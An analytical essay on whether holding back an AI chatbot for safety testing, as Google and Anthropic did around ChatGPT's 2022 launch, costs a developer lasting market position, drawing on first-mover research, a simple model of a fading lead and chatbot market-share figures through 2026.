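# Whether a short safety delay in releasing an AI system costs its developer a lasting market position

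## The chatbots held back in 2022 and the question they raise

A *safety delay* is the time a developer keeps a working AI system from the public because it might do harm. The developer can use that time to look for possible harms, though it usually has other motives for waiting as well. How such a delay affects a developer's market position became a practical question at the end of 2022, when OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released a chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary written language) while Google and the start-up Anthropic kept theirs closed. OpenAI's chatbot became famous within days. It is hard to tell whether Google and Anthropic lost a few months of business or a market position they could never regain.

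### What happened

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" meant to gather feedback (OpenAI, 2022). The staff did not expect much. According to an account that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, many employees did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. According to OpenAI's president, ChatGPT had 1 million users within five days.

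Google had shown its own chatbot eighteen months earlier, at its developer conference in May 2021. LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a language model trained on conversation, posed as the planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, according to Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021). 9to5Google reported that no Google product contained LaMDA at that point. In August 2022 Google began to let small groups of Americans who asked for access try its newest models through an app, AI Test Kitchen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). That October it extended the sign-up to New Zealand (Google, 2022). Some people outside Google could therefore try LaMDA, but the general public could not. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* attributes this to Google's worries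 about false answers, its reputation and its advertising income.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, had about 50 people and a chatbot named Claude. According to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose to do more safety testing instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the spring of 2022 instead, though the two dates may refer to different stages of training. Anthropic first offered Claude more widely in March 2023, so the delay was six or seven months by Perrigo's date and about nine months or more by Anthropic's.

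OpenAI did not release a chatbot quickly either, counting from when it had the underlying technology. The model series behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, as OpenAI noted at the launch. All three companies therefore had the main component of a chatbot well before the public could use one.

Rivals then moved fast. ChatGPT's launch reportedly set off a "code red" at Google (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*), and in February Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. One day later Microsoft added a chat feature to its search engine, Bing, using a newer OpenAI model (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft confirmed that this model was GPT-4 when OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name in March (Search Engine Land, *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded*; Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). On the day of that release, Anthropic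 invited businesses to request access to Claude through a chat page or an *API*, the interface through which other companies' software calls an AI model, for which they usually pay by the amount of text (Anthropic, 2023, *Introducing Claude*).

Access to the chatbots released late widened in steps. Google first offered Bard to people who signed up in the United States and Britain (Hsiao and Collins, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, 2023), then to anyone in some 180 countries (Android Authority, 2023), and in July to the European Union (The Star, *Google launches ChatGPT rival Bard in EU, Brazil*, 2023). Anthropic opened a public website for Claude when it released Claude 2 (Anthropic, *Claude 2*, 2023).

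| Date | Event | Who could use it | Days from ChatGPT's opening | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2021 | Google shows LaMDA | Nobody outside Google's demonstrations | 561 before | Tech Brew |
| Spring or summer 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude | Closed to the public | About 90 before, or more | Anthropic; Perrigo |
| 25 August 2022 | Google starts AI Test Kitchen | Small groups in the US, on request | 97 before | SiliconANGLE |
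| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT | The public, free | 0 | Willison |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | "Trusted testers" | 68 | Bove |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft previews Bing Chat | Limited preview with a waiting list | 69 | Microsoft |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Paying ChatGPT users; API by waiting list | 104 | Guzman; Search Engine Land |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic offers Claude | Businesses, on request | 104 | Anthropic |
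| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard | Sign-up in the US and Britain | 111 | Hsiao and Collins |
| 10 May 2023 | Google drops Bard's waiting list | Anyone in about 180 countries | 161 | Android Authority |
| 11 July 2023 | Anthropic opens claude.ai | Anyone in the US and Britain | 223 | Anthropic |
| 13 July 2023 | Google extends Bard | The EU, Brazil and others | 225 | The Star |

ChatGPT therefore had a head start of between three and a half and seven and a half months over these rivals, depending on the rival, the country and what counts as a release. That is short by the standards of most industries, but it fell in the *early window*, the period when a product category is new, rivals are few and most users choose their first product.

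### Three things a delay can cost

A *first-mover advantage* is a benefit a firm gets from entering a market before its rivals, regardless of whether its product is better. A firm that waits may miss sales during the delay, have a smaller market share for some years, or never regain its position.

A developer that delays a release certainly loses sales during the delay. Nobody could subscribe to Claude in December 2022, so Anthropic earned no subscription revenue that month. If that were the only loss, a late chatbot would, once released, win new customers as easily as an equally good and equally visible early one. Within months, its market share would settle at the level its quality and reach could support, and its launch date would no longer help explain that share.

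If early users stay with the first product for a time, a product released later would be expected to have a smaller market share for some years. Early users may stay because of *switching costs*, which are the money, time, habits or stored data a user loses by moving to a rival product. These costs protect the early product less as new users arrive who have not yet formed habits, and as existing users begin *multi-homing*, or using two or more competing products at the same time. The *half-life of a lead* is the time it takes for the part of a market share owed to an early start to fall by half. Showing that a loss is temporary in this way requires market-share figures over several years in which the gap narrows even though the later product has not become the better one.

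A permanent loss of market position requires a stronger cause. One possible cause is *increasing returns*, a feedback in which having more users makes a product more likely to win the next user. When Google opened Bard, its managers Hsiao and Collins described a way this could happen, writing that language models get better at predicting helpful responses as more people use them. Evidence of a permanent loss would be a gap that persists or widens for years after the late product has matched the early one in quality, price and reach. Even that would not be proof. If the late firm were still behind after four years, a permanent loss would be more believable, but the firm could still catch up later and refute it.

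None of the usual measures settles the question alone. *Web-visit share* is one chatbot's share of browser visits to a tracked set of chatbot sites, so it leaves out mobile apps and use through other software. *Monthly active users* are the people who used a product at least once in a month, usually as estimated by an outside firm. Someone who uses several chatbots is counted once for each. *Retention*, the share of new users still using a product after a stated time, comes closer to answering the question because a lead cannot last long if users leave. Revenue is often given as a *run rate*, which scales recent revenue up to a full year rather than counting the revenue booked in a year.

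People who write about the cost of waiting often don't say which loss they mean. Perrigo wrote in 2024 that the decision to hold Claude back "likely cost" Anthropic billions of dollars. He may well be right, but he gave no calculation, and the loss could be early subscriptions, investment that went elsewhere, or customers who never came back.

### Why the difference matters for safety

In a hypothetical market of constant size, a delay reduces a firm's share by 20 percentage points. If the firm never regains those points, it loses 20 points' worth of sales every year. If the loss instead shrinks with a half-life of *h* years, it is 20 × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*) points after *t* years, and the total over all future years is 20 × *h*/ln 2 point-years. With a half-life of one year, the total is about 29 point-years, the same as losing the full 20 points for about 17 months and then recovering completely.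 A firm can budget for a finite loss like this and weigh it against the harm that testing might prevent.

The sum depends on the market staying the same size. If the market doubles every year while the lead halves, the late firm loses the same amount of money each year, and if the lead fades more slowly, the annual loss grows. So the total loss is bounded only if the lead fades faster than the market grows, or if the market stops growing, as it must at some point.

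Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared his decision about Claude to the prisoner's dilemma, Perrigo reports. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Similarly, if two chatbot firms both test for an extra three months, neither gains ground, but a firm that tests alone gives its rival a head start. If that head start decides the market for good, the temptation to skip the tests is very large. If it only reduces the slower firm's share for a year or two, a reputation for reliability or the harm from a public failure might matter more. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was that safer technology would earn more money, which is much more likely if late entrants can recover.

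Anthropic warned in a March 2023 essay that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. The researcher Matuschak, in a published note titled *Anthropic*, found the essay unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a company that claims it will resist them owes an explanation. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that voluntary promises not to release unsafe models could easily give way to the profit motive. The strength of these objections depends a good deal on how much a firm would lose by keeping its promise, because a promise is more credible if keeping it means one bad year than if it means losing the market.

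Firms' beliefs about the loss may matter as much as its true size, because they have to decide before anyone can measure it. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, the commentary in TheWrap warned Google, "Delay long enough, and you could cede the market." Nobody had evidence for or against that at the time, and OpenAI's own staff had just underestimated their first week's users by a factor of at least ten.

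OpenAI argued that early release is a safety measure, because people who use a system in ordinary life uncover problems that its makers missed. It called this practice "iterative deployment". If that is right, some of the safety benefits expected from a delay can only come after release. Even so, by its own account, which Willison (2023) excerpted, OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more reliable before releasing it in March. But ChatGPT was already public and gaining users for most of that time. Holding back a new model is much less risky for a company that already has one on the market than for a company that has yet to release its first.

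### The market nobody saw

Measuring what Google lost would require comparing the actual market with one in which it had released LaMDA in 2021, or at least before ChatGPT. For Anthropic, the comparison would be with a market in which it had released Claude in the summer of 2022. Neither of those markets existed, and comparing Google, Anthropic and OpenAI with each other is a poor substitute because they differed in much more than their launch dates.

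OpenAI and Anthropic differed in funding. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, Bove reported, while Anthropic had raised a total of $1.5 billion by that July, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic Opens Rival AI Chatbot To Public* (2023). Microsoft's investment came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, which may have helped attract it. If so, the money was part of the benefit of the head start, and comparing only firms with similar funds would understate that benefit.

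Distribution, by contrast, favored Google. It could put a chatbot in front of its search engine's users, who number in the billions according to *An important next step on our AI journey*, its announcement of Bard. Anthropic had to reach many of its first users through partners such as the note-taking service Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora. If Google recovers from a delay, that is therefore weak evidence that a start-up would. Being early was also not enough by itself to make a company the leader. Bing Chat opened six weeks before Bard, and Microsoft had hoped to gain on Google by being first with conversational answers in search (Bass, 2023). In March 2023, *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023) described Bard as an answer to Microsoft's early lead. Bing Chat's example is a reason for caution in crediting ChatGPT's success to its release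 date.

Product quality may also explain why some people preferred ChatGPT to Google's Bard. Former Google employees rated LaMDA above ChatGPT, and one of them, Blake Lemoine, told TheWrap that it "would smoke ChatGPT", but the public could not test this. In March 2023 Google released Bard on a small version of LaMDA, chosen because it needed much less computing power. That version "failed to impress" people who knew ChatGPT, according to BGR's *Google's Bard AI Chatbot Loses The Waitlist, Adds Tons Of New Features* (2023). By May Google had moved Bard to a new model, PaLM 2, which Google's *What’s ahead for Bard* called "far more capable". A person who tried Bard in its first weeks and went back to ChatGPT may have done so out of habit or because ChatGPT was better, and only habit would count as a first-mover advantage.

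The release dates depended partly on the competition. Anthropic explained that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems was smaller. Because it deliberately waited until its product stood out less, sales figures alone cannot separate the effect of launching late from the effect of launching a less remarkable product.

Google held Bard back from the European Union while the bloc prepared to regulate AI. People there got it 225 days after ChatGPT opened, while people in Britain could sign up after 111 days. Google faced the same main rival in both places but with a different delay, so comparing Bard's later share in the two markets is more informative about the effect of delay than comparing Google with Anthropic. The comparison is still imperfect because Bard already ran on PaLM 2 when it reached the EU in July, whereas British users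 had first met a weaker version.

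## Why a head start may last or fade, and what earlier markets show

Marketing scholars and economists studied head starts long before chatbots existed, mostly in groceries, medicines and household appliances. They have proposed several reasons why the first product might keep its users and several why a later one might overtake it. They have also compared how early and late firms fared, and the results depend a good deal on which firms they included.

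### Why early users stay

People may prefer the first product simply because they know it works. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) summarizes the economist Richard Schmalensee's 1982 argument that consumers who have used the first brand successfully can be certain about it, but not about later brands. A later brand of the same quality therefore has to offer something extra, such as a lower price, to be worth the risk. How much extra depends on how much the buyer would lose by choosing badly. Someone who buys a bad washing machine may be stuck with it for years, while trying a free chatbot and disliking it wastes only a few minutes.

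The marketing scholars Carpenter and Nakamoto (1989) proposed a different reason, which free trials would not remove. When a category is new, people learn what a good product looks like by using the first one, and they judge the rest by its features. They then see a different rival as odd and an identical one as a copy. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) reports that Carpenter and Nakamoto demonstrated the effect in a controlled experiment. It also describes a field study of discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, where early chains kept an advantage even though the stores were much alike.

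Switching costs keep people with a product even if they would no longer choose it. Some arise on their own, as when a company trains its staff on one supplier's software. Others are deliberate, like airlines' frequent-flyer programs. The economist Paul Klemperer, who developed much of the theory in the 1980s, showed that these costs also give a leading firm a reason to charge more, since its existing customers are slow to leave. New customers have no such ties, so a leader that raises its prices may lose them to rivals and see its market share fall.

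Increasing returns are the most worrying cause for a late firm because they can make a lead permanent. In a 1989 model by the economist Brian Arthur, two technologies compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Some adopters prefer one technology and some the other, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Eventually, a run of chance arrivals puts one so far ahead that even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose the leader. Every later adopter then chooses the leader too, and it need not be the better technology. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, cite Arthur in warning that language models could follow this path, but also write that fast technical progress prevents stable dominance. Both claims come from their review of earlier theory, and they did not measure either effect.

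Chatbots do not fit Arthur's model very well. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but a person can use a chatbot alone. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) looked for network effects in the market for foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. They found some, since users' conversations can help train the next model and people write more tutorials for the most popular one, but judged them minor for now. They gave more weight to costs. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question costs very little, so a firm with more users has a lower training cost per user. Income from early users can also pay for the next model. These advantages are also a kind of increasing return, but a late firm with another source of money can match them, so a delay is more dangerous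 for a start-up than for Google.

### What a latecomer gains

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), a review that made "first-mover advantage" a standard term, compares the benefits of going first with four benefits of coming later. A later firm can use what the first firm paid to develop, and can wait until it is clear what customers want. New technology may give it a way into the market, and the first firm may be slow to change.

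The savings from imitation can be large. In studies from the early 1980s cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and that rivals had copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years. Other developers learned from ChatGPT's success, without spending anything, that the public wanted a chatbot. OpenAI had itself benefited when Google engineers invented and published the Transformer, the design that most large language models use. Vipra and Korinek report that after ChatGPT's release, Google stopped publishing AI papers freely and held them until it had turned the research into products. Such secrecy makes it harder for latecomers to catch up by copying.

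Google's search engine arrived several years after the first ones and came to dominate the market by being better. In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) examined how this can happen, using 124 months of sales data on eight brands in one prescription-drug market. They found that an innovative late brand could grow faster than the pioneer, win more repeat purchases, slow the pioneer's growth, and make the pioneer's marketing less effective. These advantages apply only to a late firm with something new to offer. A safety delay gives a developer that only if it uses the time to improve the product or if users care about the harms it removed.

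In *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, written ten years after their first review, Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) concluded from newer studies that entry order affects market share, but that the effect varies greatly between products and countries and fades with time. It was also weaker than the effects of price and advertising, so a late firm could overtake a pioneer by charging less or advertising more. They complained that few people had studied the advantages of following, which they suspected might be as important as those of leading.

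### A small model of a fading lead

A simple model shows how these causes combine. Suppose that every user has one chatbot and that the leading chatbot has a share *s* of all users. Each month, a fraction *r* of users keep their chatbot without reconsidering, and the number of users grows by a factor *G*, so *G* = 1.05 means growth of 5 percent. Newcomers and users who reconsider pick the leader with probability *q*.

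If the market starts the month with 100 users, 100 × *r* × *s* of them stay with the leader out of habit. The market ends the month with 100 × *G* users, so 100 × (*G* − *r*) people have made a fresh choice, and the leader wins a fraction *q* of those. Its new share *s*′ is therefore

*s*′ = [*r* × *s* + (*G* − *r*) × *q*] / *G*

Subtracting *q* from both sides gives

*s*′ − *q* = (*r*/*G*) × (*s* − *q*)

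The difference *s* − *q* is the leader's excess share, the part it has only because people chose it earlier. Each month multiplies this excess by *r*/*G*, so its half-life is ln 2 / ln(*G*/*r*) months. If 98 percent of users stay each month and the market grows by 5 percent, the half-life is about 10 months. If the market does not grow, it is about 34 months. Growth makes the lead fade faster because new users are not already in the habit of using the leader's product. Even if no user left the leader, growth of 5 percent a month would halve its excess share in about 14 months.

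So far, people in the model ignore what others use. With increasing returns, the chance of picking the leader rises with its current share, *q* = *a* + *b* × *s*, where *b* measures how strongly popularity attracts new users. The leader's share now moves toward *a*/(1 − *b*), and each month multiplies its excess over that level by 1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *r*/*G*). With the same 98 percent staying and 5 percent growth, *b* = 0.5 doubles the half-life of that excess to about 20 months. If *b* = 1 and *a* = 0, newcomers split as existing users do, and the lead never shrinks.

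The table shows what happens to a leader that starts with 90 percent of the market and faces an equally good rival. In every row but the last, the two would eventually each have half the market.

| Share staying each month (*r*) | Market growth (*G*) | Pull of popularity (*b*) | Half-life of the lead | Leader's share after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 0 | 4.5 months | 56% | 51% |
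| 0.98 | 1.05 | 0 | 10 months | 67% | 58% |
| 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 20 months | 77% | 68% |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 34 months | 81% | 75% |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 69 months | 85% | 81% |
| 0.98 | 1.05 | 1 | No end | 90% | 90% |

In the model, switching costs raise *r*, which slows the leader's decline but does not change where it ends. If the first product has become the standard by which people judge the others, *q* stays high even among people who have never used it, and some of the lead is permanent even though people can switch easily. A better product also raises *q*, so a high *q* could reflect either quality or reputation. Researchers would need other evidence to distinguish the two, such as tests in which people compare answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

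In a growing market, the late firm's loss in users fades more slowly than the gap in share. If popularity doesn't attract users, the number of extra users the leader has from its head start is multiplied by *r* each month, however fast the market grows. At *r* = 0.98, that number takes 34 months to halve, even if the gap in share halves in 10. With *b* = 0.5 and growth of 5 percent, the number of extra users rises by 1.5 percent a month while the gap in share closes.

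The model also gives a rough estimate of how much one more month of waiting widens the gap. Until a rival arrives, the leader has the whole market, so a longer delay mainly means that the gap starts to close later. If popularity does not help a product attract users, an extra month makes the gap at any later date *G*/*r* times as large. The gap is about 7 percent larger if the market grows by 5 percent in that month, and about twice as large if the market doubles. A month of testing therefore widens the gap much more in the first weeks of a new category than two years later.

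These values of *r*, *G* and *b* are illustrative, though ChatGPT's later market share and developers' API logs give some idea of the real values for chatbots. The model leaves out differences between users. Those most inclined to switch leave first, so a lead may fade quickly at the start and then more slowly as the loyal users remain. The model also leaves out multi-homing, in which someone starts using a second chatbot without giving up the first, so neither firm loses a customer.

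### When a market tips

In the model, the leader's share rises when the fraction of fresh choosers who pick it is above its current share, and falls when that fraction is below it. If *q* rises in a straight line with *b* below 1, the fraction and the share are equal at only one point, and the market settles there wherever it starts. A late firm always recovers in such a market, although it may take years.

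The outcome can be very different if *q* follows an S-shaped curve. A chatbot with few users might attract hardly anyone, because people have not heard of it and other companies have not connected their software to it. In the middle of the curve, a little more popularity could bring in many more users, and near the top there would be few left to win. One such curve is *q* = *s*²/(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²). Under it, a chatbot with 55 percent of users attracts about 60 percent of fresh choosers, so its share rises and it attracts still more. A chatbot with 45 percent attracts only about 40 percent, so its share falls. The tipping point is 50 percent, and if two equally good chatbots start on either side of it, the larger moves toward having all the users and the smaller toward having none.

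In a market like this, a safety delay could permanently damage a developer's position if competing products are equally good. Against a leader with 90 percent of users, a late rival would win about 1 percent of people making a fresh choice and could not reach the tipping point by waiting. It would have to change the curve, for example with a clearly better product, a lower price or a place on every new phone. A large enough change would remove the level at which the leader's share had settled, and even a dominant firm would then start to lose users.

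Observers of a real market cannot see the curve, but they can check which product new users choose. If the leader has 80 percent of all users but only 60 percent of new ones, its lead is fading. If it also has 80 percent of new users, its position may be stable, though that could be because its product is better rather than because it launched first.

### What the pioneer studies found

The best-known early study, Robinson and Fornell (1985), found that pioneers had a large advantage. It used PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which companies described their own business units. Among the 371 consumer-goods businesses in the sample, those that called themselves pioneers averaged a 29 percent market share, compared with 17 percent for early followers and 12 percent for late entrants, according to figures Golder and Tellis collected. Robinson (1988) found a similar pattern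 among 1,209 makers of industrial goods, with averages of 29, 21 and 15 percent.

Urban and colleagues (1986) used another private database, of frequently bought consumer goods. They estimated that the second brand in a category would get 71 percent as much market share as the first, and the third brand 58 percent as much. Researchers later turned this pattern into a rule of thumb that estimates a brand's share by dividing the first brand's share by the square root of the later brand's order of entry, which gives the same two percentages. With three brands in a market, the rule gives the first about 44 percent, close to the 43.6 percent that Urban and colleagues estimated.

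If the rule held for chatbots and there were only two, the first would have about 59 percent of the market and the second 41. The second firm would lose about 9 percentage points compared with an equal split, which is serious, but it would still have a large business. However, the rule depends only on the order of entry, so it predicts the same shares for a delay of one week as for one of ten years. Huff and Robinson (1994) reanalyzed the data from Urban and colleagues and found instead that the pioneer's advantage was larger the longer it had been alone in the market, and that its relative advantage shrank with each year of competition.

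None of these averages shows that coming first caused the larger share. Companies that go first may also have better products or more skill. Golder and Tellis point out that once Robinson and Fornell accounted for quality, price, advertising and several other factors, the remaining effect of pioneering was slightly negative and not statistically significant. That result may understate the advantage, because starting early can itself lead to better quality or a wider range. Firms also choose when to enter, and Lieberman and Montgomery noted in 1998 that studies accounting for this choice found that it mattered, particularly for market share.

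This problem is especially important for safety delays. Many late firms are late because they could not build the product sooner, and whatever slowed them down may also have hurt their sales. A developer that holds back a working chatbot to test it does not have that weakness. The old studies could therefore overstate what the developer would lose by waiting, although none of them examined a delay of this kind.

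### The pioneers missing from the data

Golder and Tellis thought the early studies had a more basic fault. The databases contained only businesses that still existed, so they left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. The databases also relied on companies' own accounts of their history, and 52 percent of the firms in PIMS called themselves pioneers, including direct competitors in the same category.

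To avoid both problems, Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books written at the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and recorded which firm had sold each product first. In 17 of the 36 categories with enough information to work out failure rates and market shares, or 47 percent, the first brand had disappeared. The pioneers' average market share in 1990 was 10 percent, and only 11 percent of them still led. In the categories that began after the Second World War, half of the pioneers had led for no more than about five years.

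A survey could misidentify the pioneer in disposable diapers. Chux sold them in 1950, eleven years before Procter & Gamble launched Pampers, but Chux is gone and many people now think Pampers came first. A database of surviving firms would leave out Chux's failure and might well record Pampers as a successful pioneer.

The 19 surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent. Including the 17 that failed, each with a share of zero, lowers the average to 10 percent. *Survivorship bias*, the error of studying only the cases that lasted, thus explains about half of the difference between 10 percent and the roughly 30 percent in earlier studies. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mostly to surveys that mistook later firms for pioneers.

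Still, a high failure rate among pioneers does not prove that going first is a disadvantage, because later firms fail too. Suppose surviving pioneers average 30 percent of the market and surviving followers 15 percent. If half of each group failed, counting the failed firms as zero lowers the averages to 15 and 7.5 percent, and pioneers still have twice the share. If half the pioneers failed but no followers did, both groups average 15 percent and pioneers have no advantage. Survivorship bias therefore always inflates pioneers' average share, but it exaggerates their relative lead only if they fail more often than followers.

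The evidence on that point is mixed. Golder and Tellis compared pioneers with "early leaders," the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. Only 8 percent of early leaders had failed, but these firms had already succeeded when Golder and Tellis picked them, so few were likely to fail later. Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban concluded in a 1995 review that entry order had no relation to long-term survival. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) examined 90 tests from 22 studies and found that leaving out failed firms had no significant effect on the results.

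VanderWerf and Mahon found that other choices in a study's design greatly affected its result. A study was more likely to find an advantage for pioneers if it measured success by market share, chose industries where an advantage was likely, or ignored differences in firms' abilities. By their estimate, a study that did all of these things and also left out failed firms had a 99 percent chance of finding that pioneers did better, compared with 8 percent for a study that did none of them.

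Lieberman and Montgomery also objected that the historical method still requires someone to decide what counts as a new product. Golder and Tellis named 3M's Thermofax as the first copying machine and treated Xerox as a late entrant. But Thermofax needed coated paper, so Xerox could just as well be called the pioneer of plain-paper copying. That definition would change Xerox from a late entrant that overtook the pioneer to a pioneer that still led its market.

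The same difficulty arises with ChatGPT. Golder and Tellis distinguished the firm that first builds a working model from the firm that first sells the product, and a company with an unreleased chatbot could only be the first kind. ChatGPT most resembles one of their early leaders, since it had the most users when the public began to adopt chatbots widely. Early leaders did much better than pioneers, with an average market share of 28 percent, and 53 percent of them still led in 1990. The high failure rate of pioneers therefore should not much reassure a firm that let a rival become the early leader. But the other 47 percent of early leaders had lost first place, so an early lead does not always last.

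The dispute remains open. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Lieberman called the problem of dead pioneers unresolved, though he thought that first movers do not do well on balance. He advised giant companies to follow quickly and said that a small start-up has little choice but to pioneer a market or at least a niche. By that reasoning, waiting in 2022 was a bigger gamble for Anthropic than for Google. Lieberman and Montgomery warned in 2012 that a fast follower may find the pioneer already entrenched or the market full of other strong rivals, so giants can also wait too long.

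### Profit and the length of a lead

Market share is easier to measure than profit, but profit matters more to a firm deciding whether to wait. Boulding and Christen (2003) used the PIMS data to study profit, accounting for the fact that firms choose when to enter. On average, the first firms to market were more profitable than followers for about 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that these firms apparently kept their larger market share but had higher costs in the long run.

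Twelve years of lower profits is a long time for a late firm in a technology business, even if the pioneer's profits eventually fall. But PIMS mostly describes established businesses from an earlier period, and competition has since become faster. In a study of 46 major innovations, Agarwal and Gort found that the average time before a competitor appeared fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986. If chatbots are like other products, a lead of a few months should give the pioneer a smaller advantage, because the advantage grows with the time the pioneer has the market to itself.

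A lead can last even when barriers to entry are low. Money market funds are easy to copy, yet Makadok (1998) found that the first fund of a given type had an average share of 29.2 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for the second and 5.7 percent for the third. The drop after second place was much steeper than the square-root rule predicts.

### The speed of the technology and of the market

Suarez and Lanzolla argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2005 that whether a lead lasts depends on how fast the technology improves and how fast the market develops. Lieberman and Montgomery summarize this argument as a grid.

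| | Market develops slowly | Market develops quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology improves slowly** | A lead can last for a long time (Scotch tape) | A lead can last if the firm has the marketing, distribution and factories to serve new customers (sewing machines) |
| **Technology improves quickly** | A lead is unlikely, even for a short time (digital cameras) | A lead is unlikely to last, though a firm may profit by getting in and out quickly (personal computers) |

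Fast technological change hurts the first firm because a rival can replace its product with a better one instead of merely copying it. A 2016 study of European mobile-phone operators, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that the pioneers of second-generation networks had advantages in market share and profit but lost them when the third generation arrived. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, similarly found that pioneers had lower shares and failed more often in categories where later firms gained most from newer technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared most about quality, and better where buyers valued variety.

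The effect of market growth is less clear. In the small model above, growth dilutes a lead because new customers make a fresh choice. But at least two studies, one using PIMS and the other using data on thousands of firms in China, found that pioneers had larger market shares in fast-growing industries. These pioneers may have been unusually good at winning new customers, which in the model means a high *q* or a strong pull of popularity. Suarez and Lanzolla's condition about marketing and distribution fits this explanation. Growth would then favor whichever firm wins the new customers, which may not be the leader.

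Vipra and Korinek applied the grid to AI models in September 2023. They judged that the market was growing fast and the technology was advancing relatively slowly, since much recent progress might have come from turning existing research into products. That puts AI in the same box as sewing machines. They concluded that a first mover could keep its advantage only by spending heavily on product development, marketing and distribution. They also thought that models improved in occasional jumps, and that a first mover had a strong incentive to make sure the next one came from its own laboratory.

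Their view of the technology is debatable. Google replaced the model behind Bard within two months of opening Bard to the public, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. If that counts as fast, AI is in the same category as personal computers, where an early lead is even less likely to last. Either way, a firm that releases late would do best to keep improving its model during the delay and to have enough money to reach users afterwards.

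Vipra and Korinek added that this could change if AI models learned to improve themselves. The technology would then advance quickly and without pauses, and they expected lasting advantages to go only to incumbents that invested even more in research, production, marketing and distribution all at once. In that case, a delay in public release might matter less than it seems, because the developer could still use the model for its own research. It would lose the income and users that an earlier release would have brought, but it could keep working on the next model.

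## ChatGPT's position from 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT reached 1 million users within five days of its launch and had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026. But its share of chatbot use fell in 2025 and early 2026 as people took up Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, originally called Bard. Estimates of the fall vary widely because the firms that track chatbots count different things.

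### Users, visits and share

OpenAI counted 700 million weekly users in July 2025 (PPC Land, 2026) and 800 million that October (Graphite, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, 2026). It announced 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026, according to *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a monthly comparison by the marketing agency Momentic. The count grew about 70 percent in 14 months. These are the company's own figures, but outside estimates are similar. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026 (ETV Bharat, *ChatGPT's Market Share Dips Below 50% For First Time*, 2026).

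ChatGPT's website stopped growing much earlier. It drew about 5.9 billion visits a month by September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chatbots are now rivaling social networks as a core layer*. In Momentic's data, the monthly total stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026. Over the last year of that period, visits to six rival sites doubled from about 2.3 to 4.6 billion a month, so ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 73 to 57 percent.

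ChatGPT's weekly users rose by half in a year while visits to its website stayed flat, probably because many people moved to the phone app. In *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, the research institute Epoch AI considered the same explanation for a similar mismatch. The number of Americans using ChatGPT's app each month grew by 87 percent between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Salience's *Similarweb 2026 Generative AI Landscape* (2026).

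Most published figures for web-visit share come from Similarweb. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (OECD.AI, 2026) explains that Similarweb estimates visits from a panel of millions of internet users, data that some websites share with it, and public information. The table shows Similarweb's figures, as various outlets reported them, alongside the series that Momentic calculates from Similarweb's data.

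| Date | Similarweb's share for ChatGPT, as reported | Share among Momentic's seven sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 86.6% | – |
| February 2025 | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| May 2025 | – | 79.0% |
| June 2025 | 78.3% | – |
| October 2025 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| January 2026 | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| February 2026 | 61.7% | – |
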